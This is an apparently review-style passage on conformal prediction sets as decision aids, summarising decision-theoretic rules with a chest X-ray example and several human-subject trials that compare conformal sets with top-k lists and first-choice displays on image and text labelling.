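Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, argue that prediction sets are the right way to represent uncertainty for a risk-averse agent. Such an agent accepts a lower average result in exchange for a high probability of one that is good enough. It looks for the action with the highest value at risk, which is the largest utility that an action reaches with a probability of at least 1 − α.

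For an agent who has only the set to go on, Kiyani and colleagues recommend the max-min rule:

chosen action = the action a that maximises the smallest u(a, y) over all labels y in the set

Here u(a, y) is the utility of action a if the true label is y. In other words, the agent finds the worst result of each action over the labels in the set and takes the action whose worst result is best. Kiyani and colleagues tried the rule on chest X-rays, with utilities that they drew up with the help of AI:

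| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the set is "normal, COVID-19". The lowest utility is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for additional testing, so the rule selects testing. If the patient has an 85% chance of being healthy and a 15% chance of having COVID-19, the average utility is 8.5 for no action and 4.6 for testing, so someone who maximises the average would send the patient home. At α = 0.1, the value at risk is 0 for no action, because 85% is less than the required 90%, and 4 for testing, so a risk-averse agent would test. At α = 0.2, the value at risk of no action would be 10, and the risk-averse agent would also send the patient home.

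The rule's guarantee follows from coverage. When the set contains the true label, the result is at least as good as the worst case the agent considered. The set contains the true label in at least a share 1 − α of cases, so the utility falls below that worst case in at most a share α. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, for α below 0.5, no rule based only on the sets gives a better guarantee of this kind against the least favourable data consistent with the coverage.

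Kiyani and colleagues also show that a risk-averse agent loses nothing by using sets, even compared with an agent who knows the true probabilities. This result applies to sets built for the purpose from the utilities. A RAPS set, which doesn't take treatments into account, may be worse. They call their practical method for building suitable sets risk-averse calibration.

An experiment with an image classifier and no human participants compared risk-averse calibration with choosing the action that has the highest expected utility under calibrated probabilities. Acting on the probabilities gave the highest average utility but led to no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-averse calibration at α = 0.02 reduced this to under 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations, the method at α = 0.05 cut bad recommendations by 75% but lowered average utility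 by 15%.

In the X-ray table, additional testing has the best worst case for any set with two or more labels, so the rule reduces to acting on a single-label set and ordering tests for everything else. This is a sensible way to decide between accepting and checking, but it depends on having one option that is tolerable for every condition. It also means that the physician does not use the difference between "normal, COVID-19" and "pneumonia, COVID-19" until the tests come back.

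### Which decisions the rule fits

The max-min rule disregards every label outside the set, however bad the consequences if it is the true one. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this is dangerous for someone who cares about the average loss, since a rare catastrophe can dominate an average. They derive a different rule, which minimises

worst loss inside the set + α × (the excess, if any, of the worst loss outside the set over the worst loss inside it)

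Wang and Dobriban used the same X-ray task, converted utilities into losses, and multiplied the losses for serious mismatches by ten. Sending a COVID-19 patient home then has a loss of 100, and testing a healthy person has a loss of 6. If the set contains only "normal", the max-min rule always selects no action. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, where the lower score is better, no action scores 0 + α × 100 and testing scores 6. No action is better at α = 0.05, where it scores 5, but at α = 0.1 it scores 10, so the physician should order tests even though the set contains only "normal". In their simulations with the tenfold losses, this method almost eliminated the worst mistakes, whereas the losses of risk-averse calibration grew sharply at larger values of α. With the original losses, their method made fewer of the worst mistakes than risk-averse calibration but had a slightly higher average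 loss.

Another weakness is that the safety guarantee is an average over all patients. With α = 0.05, about 5 patients in 100 may get a result below the promised minimum. If 10 of the 100 have surgery, all 5 could be among them, and half of the operations would fall short. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) address this in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* by building sets whose coverage holds separately for the cases that lead to each action. This makes the guarantee more useful to a surgeon, but the sets may have to be larger, and more patients may get the cautious default.

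The argument also requires that the true label be the same whatever the expert does. Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on whether the physician prescribes antibiotics, but whether the patient recovers within a month may depend on the drug. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, show that when the outcome depends on the action, each action needs its own set of possible outcomes, and the sets must cover the outcome of the action that the decision rule then selects. Using a single set as if the outcome were fixed can lose both coverage and utility.

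The rule therefore suits decisions like whether to test, isolate or treat a patient who already has some condition. The options should be few, someone must be able to assign reasonable numerical values to the results, and avoiding a bad result should matter more than improving the average result. If missing a diagnosis that the set left out would be catastrophic, Wang and Dobriban's version is safer.

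### A radiologist choosing a diagnosis

The max-min rule picks the diagnosis with the highest worst-case utility. Suppose a radiologist reading a chest X-ray sees the set "normal, pneumonia" and has to enter one diagnosis. If the aim is accuracy, a correct diagnosis has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. The worst case is 0 for "normal", because the patient may have pneumonia, and for "pneumonia", because the patient may be healthy. It is also 0 for "COVID-19", which isn't in the set. All diagnoses tie, as they do for every set of two or more labels, so the rule helps only when the set has a single label, which is when the radiologist needs the least help.

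If missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, the rule breaks the tie crudely, by selecting "pneumonia" for every such set, whether the probability of pneumonia is 30% or 70%. The rule is more helpful when the radiologist can also recommend a CT scan, which corresponds to additional testing in the table. Kiyani and colleagues thus have a good case for using sets to decide what to do next with the patient, but a weak one for using them to choose a diagnosis.

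Their optimality result also assumes that the agent has no information about the label except the set. A radiologist normally has the clinical history, which Agarwal and colleagues found to be valuable. The radiologist could keep the guarantee by following the rule and disregarding the history, but the guarantee no longer applies if the history leads to a different action, even a better one.

Hullman and colleagues are right that the set leaves this radiologist's decision open. Their criticism of accuracy as a measure of success also applies to the formula for J, which counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equal errors. But the advantage of calibrated probabilities holds for an ideal user, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were not ideal users. The AI model, from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their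 assessments on average. Their own probability estimates moved towards the model's output, so they did not simply ignore it. Their assessments improved when its predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the model's output too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. None of them saw a conformal set. Seeing a long set might have discouraged them from moving towards the model's prediction when the model was uncertain. But a radiologist who suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on the X-ray, and then finds "pneumonia" in the set, could count that shadow twice as evidence just as easily.

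## Accuracy with conformal sets and with fixed-length lists

The main experiment comparing conformal sets with top-k lists is a trial that Cresswell and colleagues published in 2024. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, and randomly assigned the kind of help each participant got. The participants were members of the public recruited through Prolific, and the tasks required only everyday knowledge and fluent English.

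### Three tasks and three kinds of help

The first task used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken from awkward angles. Participants saw each photograph for 0.22 seconds and picked one of 20 labels, such as "envelope" or "bottle opener". In the GoEmotions task, they read a Reddit comment and chose which of ten emotions it expressed. In the Few-NERD task, they read a sentence from Wikipedia and classified a highlighted name as one of 20 types, such as athlete, political party or body of water.

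Each task had three groups of 50 people. One group had no help, one saw the model's three highest-ranked labels, and one saw a RAPS set. Both assisted groups also saw the stated coverage, in a line such as "There is a 94% probability the answer is one of", and could still choose any label on the full list. Everyone practised on 20 cases and then classified 100 photographs or 50 texts, with a bonus for accuracy. They saw the correct answer after every case, so they could learn when the suggestions tended to fail. Berger and colleagues found this kind of feedback to be rare in similar studies.

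Cresswell and colleagues used models that were already old in 2024. For the photographs, they used a version of CLIP, a general-purpose image model from 2021, without training it for the task. For the texts, they used versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained on each dataset.

| Task | Model alone | Coverage, top-3 lists | Coverage, conformal sets | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
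| ObjectNet | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| GoEmotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Few-NERD | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

### Why the coverage had to match

Cresswell and colleagues matched the error rates of the sets and the lists on the calibration sample, so that a difference in accuracy would not simply reflect how often each contained the right answer. On the new cases in the table, the lists had slightly higher coverage in all three tasks, so higher coverage cannot explain any advantage of the sets.

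The sets were still shorter than the lists on average, and their size varied with the model's uncertainty. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the sets' advantage to both differences, but the trial can't separate their effects. They are also hard to separate in principle, because the sets can match the coverage of a three-label list with fewer labels only by being short where the model is likely to be right. A developer who wants the better display doesn't need to know which difference matters. Researchers could find out by showing another group three labels for every case, with a note of how many the conformal set would have contained, so that the group gets the signal of uncertainty without the shorter list.

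Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's scores and ranking, and showed the labels in the order of the full list. A third difference, arguably, was therefore that a conformal set with only one label revealed the model's top-scoring label, while three unranked labels did not. A fixed-length list that was ranked or included scores might have performed better against the conformal sets.

Sets with the same coverage can also differ in how useful they are. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) includes a few settings in which simulated experts were less accurate with conformal sets than with sets from another method, although the conformal sets had higher coverage.

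### Accuracy and speed

On GoEmotions, participants were right in 59.1% of cases with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed-length lists. Judging from the effect sizes, participants without help were right about half the time. The table gives the effect sizes (d) for all three tasks. A d of 0.5 means two groups' average accuracies differ by half a standard deviation of the participants' accuracies. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of help were equally useful.

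| Comparison | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists over no help | d = 0.3, p = 0.1 | d = 0.8, p < 0.001 | d = 0.6, p = 0.003 |
| Sets over no help | d = 0.8, p < 0.001 | d = 1.0, p < 0.001 | d = 1.0, p < 0.001 |
| Sets over lists | d = 0.5, p = 0.01 | d = 0.4, p = 0.02 | d = 0.7, p = 0.0008 |

Accuracy was moderately higher with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists in every task. The lists improved accuracy on the texts, but their effect on ObjectNet was too small to distinguish from chance.

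Cresswell and colleagues departed from their preregistered plan by replacing a collection of Twitter posts with Few-NERD, after finding that many of the posts weren't in English, and by using a simpler statistical test. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage of the sets. Two-sided tests would double the p-values in the last row to about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.0016, still below the usual limit of 0.05. The GoEmotions result would not be convincing alone, but the sets had an advantage in all three tasks, each with a separate group of participants.

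Sets did not reliably save time. On Few-NERD, participants with sets were clearly faster than those with lists or no help (d = 0.9 for both comparisons). They were also the fastest on ObjectNet, but that difference could be due to chance. On GoEmotions, participants without help were fastest. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that reading and weighing the suggestions can take as much time as a shortlist saves.

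### Longer sets and a weaker model

After the main trial, Cresswell and colleagues recruited 150 more people for three follow-up runs. One run repeated the GoEmotions task with the same model and the same α but a less well tuned version of RAPS, which increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels. Accuracy was 56.9% with these larger sets, compared with 59.1% with the original sets and 55.4% with the fixed-length lists. People did about as well as before with sets of any given size, but the less well tuned version produced fewer single-label sets, and people were most accurate with those.

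The 2.2-point gap fits the idea that shorter sets are better at the same coverage, but it is weak evidence. It is small relative to the standard errors of 1.2 and 1.3 points, and the two groups took part at different times. The run also can't separate the effect of length from that of the uncertainty signal, since poorer tuning changed both.

The other two runs repeated the ObjectNet task with a smaller CLIP model, which was right in 61.1% of cases, compared with 83.3% for the larger one. Its top-3 lists missed the true label in 19.5% of the calibration cases, so both the lists and the sets had a target coverage of about 80%. Switching to the stronger model helped people with sets much more than people with lists. With the stronger model, many more of the sets contained a single label, while the lists still had three. Better models should therefore widen the advantage of sets over unranked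 lists.

The effect on people was still small compared with the difference between the models. In Cresswell and colleagues' chart of these runs, average human accuracy is roughly between 85% and 89% for both models and both displays. Participants could recognise most of the objects themselves and relied on the suggestions only for the rest.

### Gains from singletons

Cresswell and colleagues also grouped the cases by the size of their conformal set, including cases that participants had seen with a fixed-length list or no help. The sets had the largest advantage when they contained one label, and larger sets tended to help less. The researchers had not planned this analysis and did not test it for significance, but the pattern was similar in all three tasks.

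People without help were also faster and more accurate on the cases where the model produced singletons, so the high accuracy with singletons is partly due to easy cases. The benefit of the display is only the difference from the other groups on the same cases. That difference makes sense because, when the model is confident, a top-3 list adds two labels that are almost certainly wrong, and someone who saw an object for a fifth of a second may well pick one of them.

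If most of the benefit in Cresswell and colleagues' trial comes from cases with one label, a system that always showed the model's first choice, marked "confident" or "not confident", might do just as well. The trial had no group using such a system, so it is unclear whether sets have an advantage over it. The score in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* produces more singletons (sets with one label) at the same coverage. It would be an obvious candidate for a trial, but its evaluation used only datasets, including multiple-choice questions for language models. The additional singletons would come from cases where the model is less certain, so they might help people less than the ones in Cresswell and colleagues' trial did.

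### The team and the model alone

On ObjectNet, people with conformal sets were more accurate than both people without help and the model alone, so the team achieved complementarity. But people without help were already more accurate than the model on this task. On GoEmotions and Few-NERD, the model alone was more accurate than the people in all three groups.

The gap on GoEmotions was about eight points, 59.1% against 67.2%. The sets contained the true label in 91.8% of cases, so coverage was not the obstacle. Participants chose correctly in at most 64% of those cases (0.591/0.918). The corresponding limit for the lists is 59%. Participants would have done better by always taking the model's first choice, but the display showed it to them only when the set contained a single label.

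The GoEmotions task also favoured the model. For the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the set contained admiration, approval and optimism. The reference answer was optimism, but approval seems just as reasonable. The model had learned from thousands of comments how the dataset's annotators drew such distinctions, while participants had 20 practice cases. Part of the model's lead may therefore come from familiarity with the annotators' habits rather than a better understanding of emotions.

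Accuracy on ObjectNet varied widely between labels. Its standard deviation across labels was 13.4 points for the model and 7.8 for people without help. People with sets tended to do worse than people without help on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, which the model classified poorly. On backpacks, books, bottles, bottle openers, candles and sandals, people with sets sometimes did better than both people without help and the model alone. A display that raises average accuracy can therefore lower it for some labels, which in a clinic might be particular diseases. Gains can also differ between groups of people, as a later section describes.

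### How often people chose from the set

Cresswell and colleagues define the adoption rate as the share of answers that participants took from the suggested labels, so it measures reliance rather than trust.

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption, top-3 lists | Adoption, conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| GoEmotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Few-NERD | 98% | 99% | 99% |

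People given conformal sets followed them about as often as the stated coverage justified, and people given fixed-length lists followed them slightly more often. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the sets may help people better judge when to trust them. A simpler explanation is that a longer list is more likely to contain the label a person would have chosen anyway. The differences are only two points at most.

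An adoption rate that matches the sets' coverage also does not mean that people departed from the sets in the right cases. On GoEmotions, the sets lacked the true label in about 8% of cases, and participants chose a label outside the set in about 8%, so the adoption rate was about 92%. Reliance would be ideal if these were the same cases. But the rate would be the same if participants had followed every set that lacked the true label (over-reliance) and rejected as many sets that contained it (under-reliance).

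### Later trials

The closest thing to a replication is by the same research group. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested 600 lay participants on three new tasks: recognising occupations in photographs, recognising occupations from short biographies, and recognising emotions in recorded speech. The models again dated from 2021 or earlier, and were right in 70% to 79% of cases. All the sets had a target coverage of 90%.

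In the comparison with no help, the results agree with the first trial. Cresswell and colleagues reported these results as odds ratios for eight groups of cases, divided by the age or gender of the person shown, described or heard. With ordinary conformal sets, the odds of a correct answer were between 1.06 and 1.63 times those without help, and the increase was statistically significant in five of the eight groups. An odds ratio of 1.4, for example, would raise a success rate of 60% to about 68%.

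No group in this trial saw fixed-length lists. One group saw "average-k" sets, which contain every label whose softmax score exceeds a cut-off chosen to give a certain average number of labels. These sets also vary in size but lack the conformal guarantee. Their odds ratios, between 1.07 and 1.91, were similar to those for the conformal sets. This suggests that people benefit from seeing fewer labels when the model is confident, and that it matters less whether a conformal method produced the sets. The guarantee would then mainly help developers, who can choose the error rate in advance.

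Conformal sets have done less well against displays that include confidence scores. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that on easy images, participants were no more accurate with conformal sets than with the model's first choice or a top-k list, and were sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those used for calibration. Both of the other displays included softmax probabilities, according to *conformal prediction and people* (2024), a blog post about the same experiment. This fits the suspicion that the unranked lists in Cresswell and colleagues' trial were easy to beat, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. For example, the lists with probabilities were much longer, at ten labels.

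Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the comparison of conformal sets with fixed-length lists at equal coverage. Cresswell's December 2025 talk, *Conformal Prediction*, presented the original trial, the image-labelling experiment and the group's own second trial. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise cites only studies from 2023 and 2024 for the claim that sets are useful to human decision makers.

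### Stronger models

A stronger model changes the comparison with the model alone more than the comparison between displays. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who receives a single label as advice:

joint accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − F) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × H

Here p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI when each works alone. H is how often the person follows correct advice after a wrong first opinion, and F is how often the person follows wrong advice after a correct first opinion. The formula assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently.

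Suppose a person is right 75% of the time alone. They follow correct advice in 90% of the cases they would otherwise get wrong, and wrong advice in 50% of the cases they would otherwise get right. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 85.5%, which is higher than either alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it gives 94.5%, slightly worse than the model alone. The person behaves the same way in both cases, but with the second model there are far fewer wrong labels to correct and more right ones to reject by mistake. When the AI is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice therefore improves the result.

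*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, with more than 420 lay participants on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the participants' majority vote was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. On one set of factual questions the model reached 98.3%, and Xu and colleagues left that set out of their tests of teamwork because there was almost nothing to improve.

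Participants then saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. On 122 such test questions, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone reached 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. Participants' accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second improvement could be due to chance. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, so showing the model's preferred answer also has a drawback.

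None of the participants saw conformal sets, and experts might have caught more of the model's errors. But conformal sets probably would not have made a large difference with a very accurate model. When the model's first choice is right more often than the target coverage requires, a well-designed method can give nearly every case a single label. People would then see almost the same output as from an ordinary classifier, and together with the model they could beat its accuracy only if they recognised the few single labels that were wrong.

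## Long sets, hard cases and altered images

The conformal sets in Cresswell and colleagues' main trial held fewer than three labels on average, out of 10 or 20. When there are hundreds of possible labels or the photographs are poor, a set can contain dozens of labels, and a person may fail to find the right one. Dongping Zhang, Angelos Chatzimparmpas, Negar Kamali and Jessica Hullman studied such sets in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, the experiment in which sets did less well against displays with confidence scores. They preregistered their analysis and presented the results in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

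### A task with 1,000 labels

Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 members of the US public through Prolific and assigned 150 to each of four conditions. One group saw no predictions. Another saw the model's first choice with its softmax score, and a third saw a top-10 list with scores. The last group saw a RAPS set, sorted by the model's confidence but without scores. Everyone could choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, from the display or by using a search tool to enter keywords or browse a tree of categories. Each participant labelled 16 photographs and earned $4 plus 25 cents per correct answer.

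The model was a Wide ResNet, a 2016 design, and classified 82% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Four of each participant's 16 photographs were unaltered. The researchers had digitally added frost, snow or one of three kinds of blur to the other twelve, creating a distribution shift. From a list of 15 alterations, they chose the five that reduced the model's accuracy the most.

"Easy" and "hard" in this experiment refer to difficulty for the model. A photograph counted as easy if the negative logarithm of the model's score for the true label was at most 0.72, which corresponds to a score of about 49% or more. A label with that score is nearly always the model's first choice, so the model was right on every easy photograph in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues then divided the easy and hard photographs by whether their sets were short or long for their group, and picked ten photographs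 of each kind:

| Photographs | Average set size | First choice right | True label in top-10 list | True label in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, easy, shorter sets | 2.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unaltered, easy, longer sets | 19.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unaltered, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Unaltered, hard, longer sets | 51.1 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
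| Altered, easy, shorter sets | 5.0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Altered, easy, longer sets | 28.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

This selection has far more long sets than a user would normally see. In the pool the researchers drew the unaltered photographs from, the median set for an easy photograph had one label.

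### Accuracy by kind of photograph

The table gives participants' accuracy as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. Dashes stand for results that they plotted without stating a number.

| Photographs | No help | First choice | Top-10 list | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, shorter sets | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unaltered, hard, longer sets | – | – | – | 52.8% |
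| Altered, easy, all sets | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On hard unaltered photographs, people with sets were right in 74.2% of cases when the sets were short (8.0 labels on average) and 52.8% when they were long (51.1 labels). A sentence in the preprint gives the average sizes as 2.6 and 19.5, but those are the averages for easy photographs. People with short sets were clearly more accurate than people who saw only the first choice. They were also more accurate than people with top-10 lists, but that difference is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap (66.5% to 81.3% for short sets and 56.4% to 71.7% for lists).

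On easy altered photographs, people did worst with sets and best with the first choice alone. All three displays contained the true label every time, so the ten-point gap must come from how people used them. Zhang and colleagues pooled the short and long sets here because the results were similar, which suggests that length was not the only problem. The missing scores may also have mattered, because a score of 90% beside the first label gives people a reason to stop looking that they don't get from a set of five labels without scores.

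The same difference could have favoured sets on hard unaltered photographs. The model's first choice was right on only four of the ten such photographs with shorter sets, so a high score beside it would often have drawn people to a wrong label. This explanation is speculative because no group saw a set with scores or a list without them.

Prediction sets had their largest advantage on hard altered photographs with about 30 labels per set, where accuracy rose from 23.6% without help to 45.1% with sets. The model's first choice was wrong on all ten photographs, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. When sets had about 91 labels, people who used them did no better than people with no help, and those who saw the first choice or the top-10 list did worse.

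These comparisons partly reflect the design, because the first choice is by definition almost always right on easy photographs and often wrong on hard ones. Averaged over all photographs, the three displays raised accuracy by similar amounts, from 41% without help to 63% with the first choice, 64% with lists and 66% with sets.

Whether people with sets do better than the model alone also depends on the kind of photograph. On unaltered photographs, the model and people with sets were each right in 73% of cases and people alone in 53%, so there was no complementarity with sets. On altered photographs, the model was right in 52% of cases, people alone in 38%, people with sets in 63%, and people with either of the other two displays in 59%. The 11-point gain with sets over the model is sizeable, but half the photographs in the sample were hard by design.

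The intervals are probably too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between photographs of the same kind. There were only ten photographs, and another ten could give noticeably different figures.

### Searching a long set

Zhang and colleagues suggest that long sets take too much effort to use. A person has to read and reject many wrong labels before reaching the right one, and may settle for a plausible wrong label first. This reduces the benefit of the higher coverage that longer sets provide.

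The coverage figures support this account. On hard unaltered photographs with long sets, the set included the true label in about 90% of cases, but people were right in only 52.8%. So in at least 37% of cases, they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the screen. With short sets, this happened in at least 16% of cases. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* simulates two users, an expert verifier and a random guesser. On the photographs with long sets, the verifier would have been right 90% of the time and the guesser only a few percent, so real participants were about halfway between.

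Zhang and colleagues also report that when people answered wrongly on unaltered photographs, they had overlooked a displayed true label in 60% of cases with sets and 80% with top-10 lists. Both figures look low. Across the two easy and two hard groups, the sets lacked the true label on only 2 of the 40 photographs (5%), but people with sets were wrong in 27% of cases. More than 80% of their errors should therefore have occurred with the true label displayed. By either estimate, most errors came from choosing badly within the display.

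Hullman and colleagues offer a theoretical version of the same idea, based on rational inattention, an economic model in which people weigh the benefit of information against the mental effort of processing it. Working through 1,000 labels takes more effort than a correct answer is worth, so a sensible person checks only some of them. A prediction set shortens the list without any effort from the person, who can then concentrate on the labels that remain. On this view, a set of 91 labels is little help to someone who would have thought of a few good candidates anyway. How long people search should also depend on the stakes. Participants could gain 25 cents for each correct answer, whereas a dermatologist looking for a melanoma might search for longer if time allowed.

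About 39% of participants with sets said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them, compared with 17% of those who saw only the model's first choice. About 23% in both groups said they formed their own opinion first. People with sets also chose answers outside the display less often. For unaltered photographs, 90% of them took every answer from the display, compared with 39% of those who saw only the first choice. For altered photographs, the figures were 48% and 3%. Part of this difference arises because sets show more options.

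Even when people chose the wrong label, help from the AI could bring them closer to the right one. Zhang and colleagues counted the steps between the chosen label and the true one in the tree of categories, where two breeds of dog are closer than a dog and a truck. On hard unaltered photographs with short sets, the average distance was 1.5 steps with sets, 1.8 with either of the other displays and 2.4 without help. Correct answers count as zero steps, so part of this difference reflects accuracy. However, people who saw the first choice were about as accurate as people without help and still had a lower average distance, so their wrong answers must have been closer to the true label. The value of a closer wrong answer depends on the task. Confusing two harmless growths matters little, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole can have serious consequences even though the two may be close in a tree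 of skin conditions.

### Separating long sets from hard photographs

The fall from 74.2% to 52.8% can't all be due to set length, because the two groups contained different photographs, and photographs that confuse a model often confuse people too. Among the hard unaltered photographs, participants' answers without help were on average 2.4 steps from the truth for those with short sets and 3.8 steps for those with long sets. Cresswell and colleagues found the same tendency in all three of their tasks.

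For the altered photographs, shorter sets improved accuracy over no help, but longer sets did not. When the sets averaged 30 labels, people were right in 45.1% of cases, compared with 23.6% without help, a gain of 21.5 points. When the sets averaged 91 labels, people were right in 51.1% of cases, compared with 52.2% without help. Comparing accuracy with longer and shorter sets directly is misleading because people happened to recognise the photographs with longer sets more easily, for reasons that Zhang and colleagues could not identify.

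A cleaner test is to show different people sets of different lengths for the same image. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez did this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 Prolific participants on 1,200 noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. Their questionnaires covered every set that a conformal method could produce with their classifier for each photograph. When the researchers grouped photographs by difficulty and participants by skill, people were more likely to be right with smaller sets.

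*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) reanalysed these data using only sets that contained the true label. Smaller sets again gave higher accuracy, unless the task was too easy. The exception makes sense, since someone who recognises a clear photograph of a bear will choose "bear" from any list that includes it.

Part of this result is automatic, because some participants had to choose from the set, and a set containing only the true label guaranteed them a correct answer. The sets also had at most 16 labels, so the experiment does not show what happens with 30 to 90. Still, it avoids the main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' comparison between short and long sets, and it supports the same conclusion. Cresswell and colleagues' follow-up, which used slightly larger sets, also supports that conclusion, but more weakly.

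### Coverage on altered photographs

The coverage guarantee does not apply to altered photographs, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration sample. Sets can nevertheless keep much of their coverage if the model becomes less sure of itself. Blur tends to spread the softmax scores over more labels, so more labels are needed to reach the threshold and the set grows. A top-10 list cannot grow. Zhang and colleagues measured both on the full pool of photographs, with these results for the alterations they used:

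| Alteration | First choice right | Coverage, top-10 lists | Coverage, sets | Median set size, hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 98% | 96% | 15 |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 81% | 91% | 59 |
| Snow | 51% | 79% | 86% | 41 |
| Frost | 43% | 70% | 76% | 46 |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 66% | 73% | 44 |
| Glass blur | 29% | 55% | 72% | 63 |

Coverage fell for every alteration, though less for sets than for lists. On the 40 altered photographs shown to participants, the sets contained the true label in 38 cases (95%), compared with an average of about 80% over the five alterations in the pool. The top-10 lists had 70% coverage in both the experiment and the pool. The choice of photographs therefore favoured sets over lists, presumably by accident, and the advantage of sets on hard altered photographs would probably have been smaller in a representative sample.

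The advantage also depends on the kind of shift. Sets grow only if the model's scores become less certain. A model that stays confident while making more mistakes will produce short sets that miss the true label, and people are likely to trust those sets because they are short. A later section describes how coverage can fail in this way on medical images.

### Willingness to pay

After the last photograph, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to have the same display for another 16 photographs. They compared the answers with the extra bonus that each display had earned over no help:

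| Display | Average payment offered | Extra bonus earned |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1.70 | $0.86 |
| Top-10 list | $1.84 | $0.88 |
| Conformal set | $1.78 | $0.98 |

People offered to pay about twice as much for the help as it earned them in bonuses. Sets earned the most, but people offered slightly more for lists. The differences are well within the margin of error, so payment hardly varied with the display. Lists lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 30.1% on one group of photographs, but the people who used them did not value them any less.

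Participants had no good way to judge the benefit, because none had worked both with and without the display. They may also have been willing to pay to reduce their effort, which the bonus does not reflect. Zhang and colleagues call the measure imperfect. At the least, a developer should not choose between displays by asking users which they would pay for.

### When to show, shorten or withhold a set

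When the model is very likely to be right, its first choice with a score seems to be the best display. When it is unsure and the set is short, the set is better. Long sets are harder, and a simple limit on length would not work well for them. The longer sets for easy altered photographs averaged 28 labels, and people would have done better with the first choice, while the shorter sets for hard altered photographs averaged 30, and people did much better with the set. A system in use can't sort photographs as Zhang and colleagues did, because that requires the true label. It could use the top softmax score as well as the length of the set, but under distribution shift that score may be wrong too.

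Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for hard altered images that need very long sets. Their results give this some support, since sets of 91 labels gave people more to read without improving their accuracy. But sets of 30 labels, which most designers would consider far too long, were the most useful in the experiment. The difference in usefulness depended at least partly on how well people could classify the images without help. Before choosing a cut-off, a developer would need to record unaided answers and compare them with assisted ones at each set length. Withholding a set amounts to deferral, which a later section covers.

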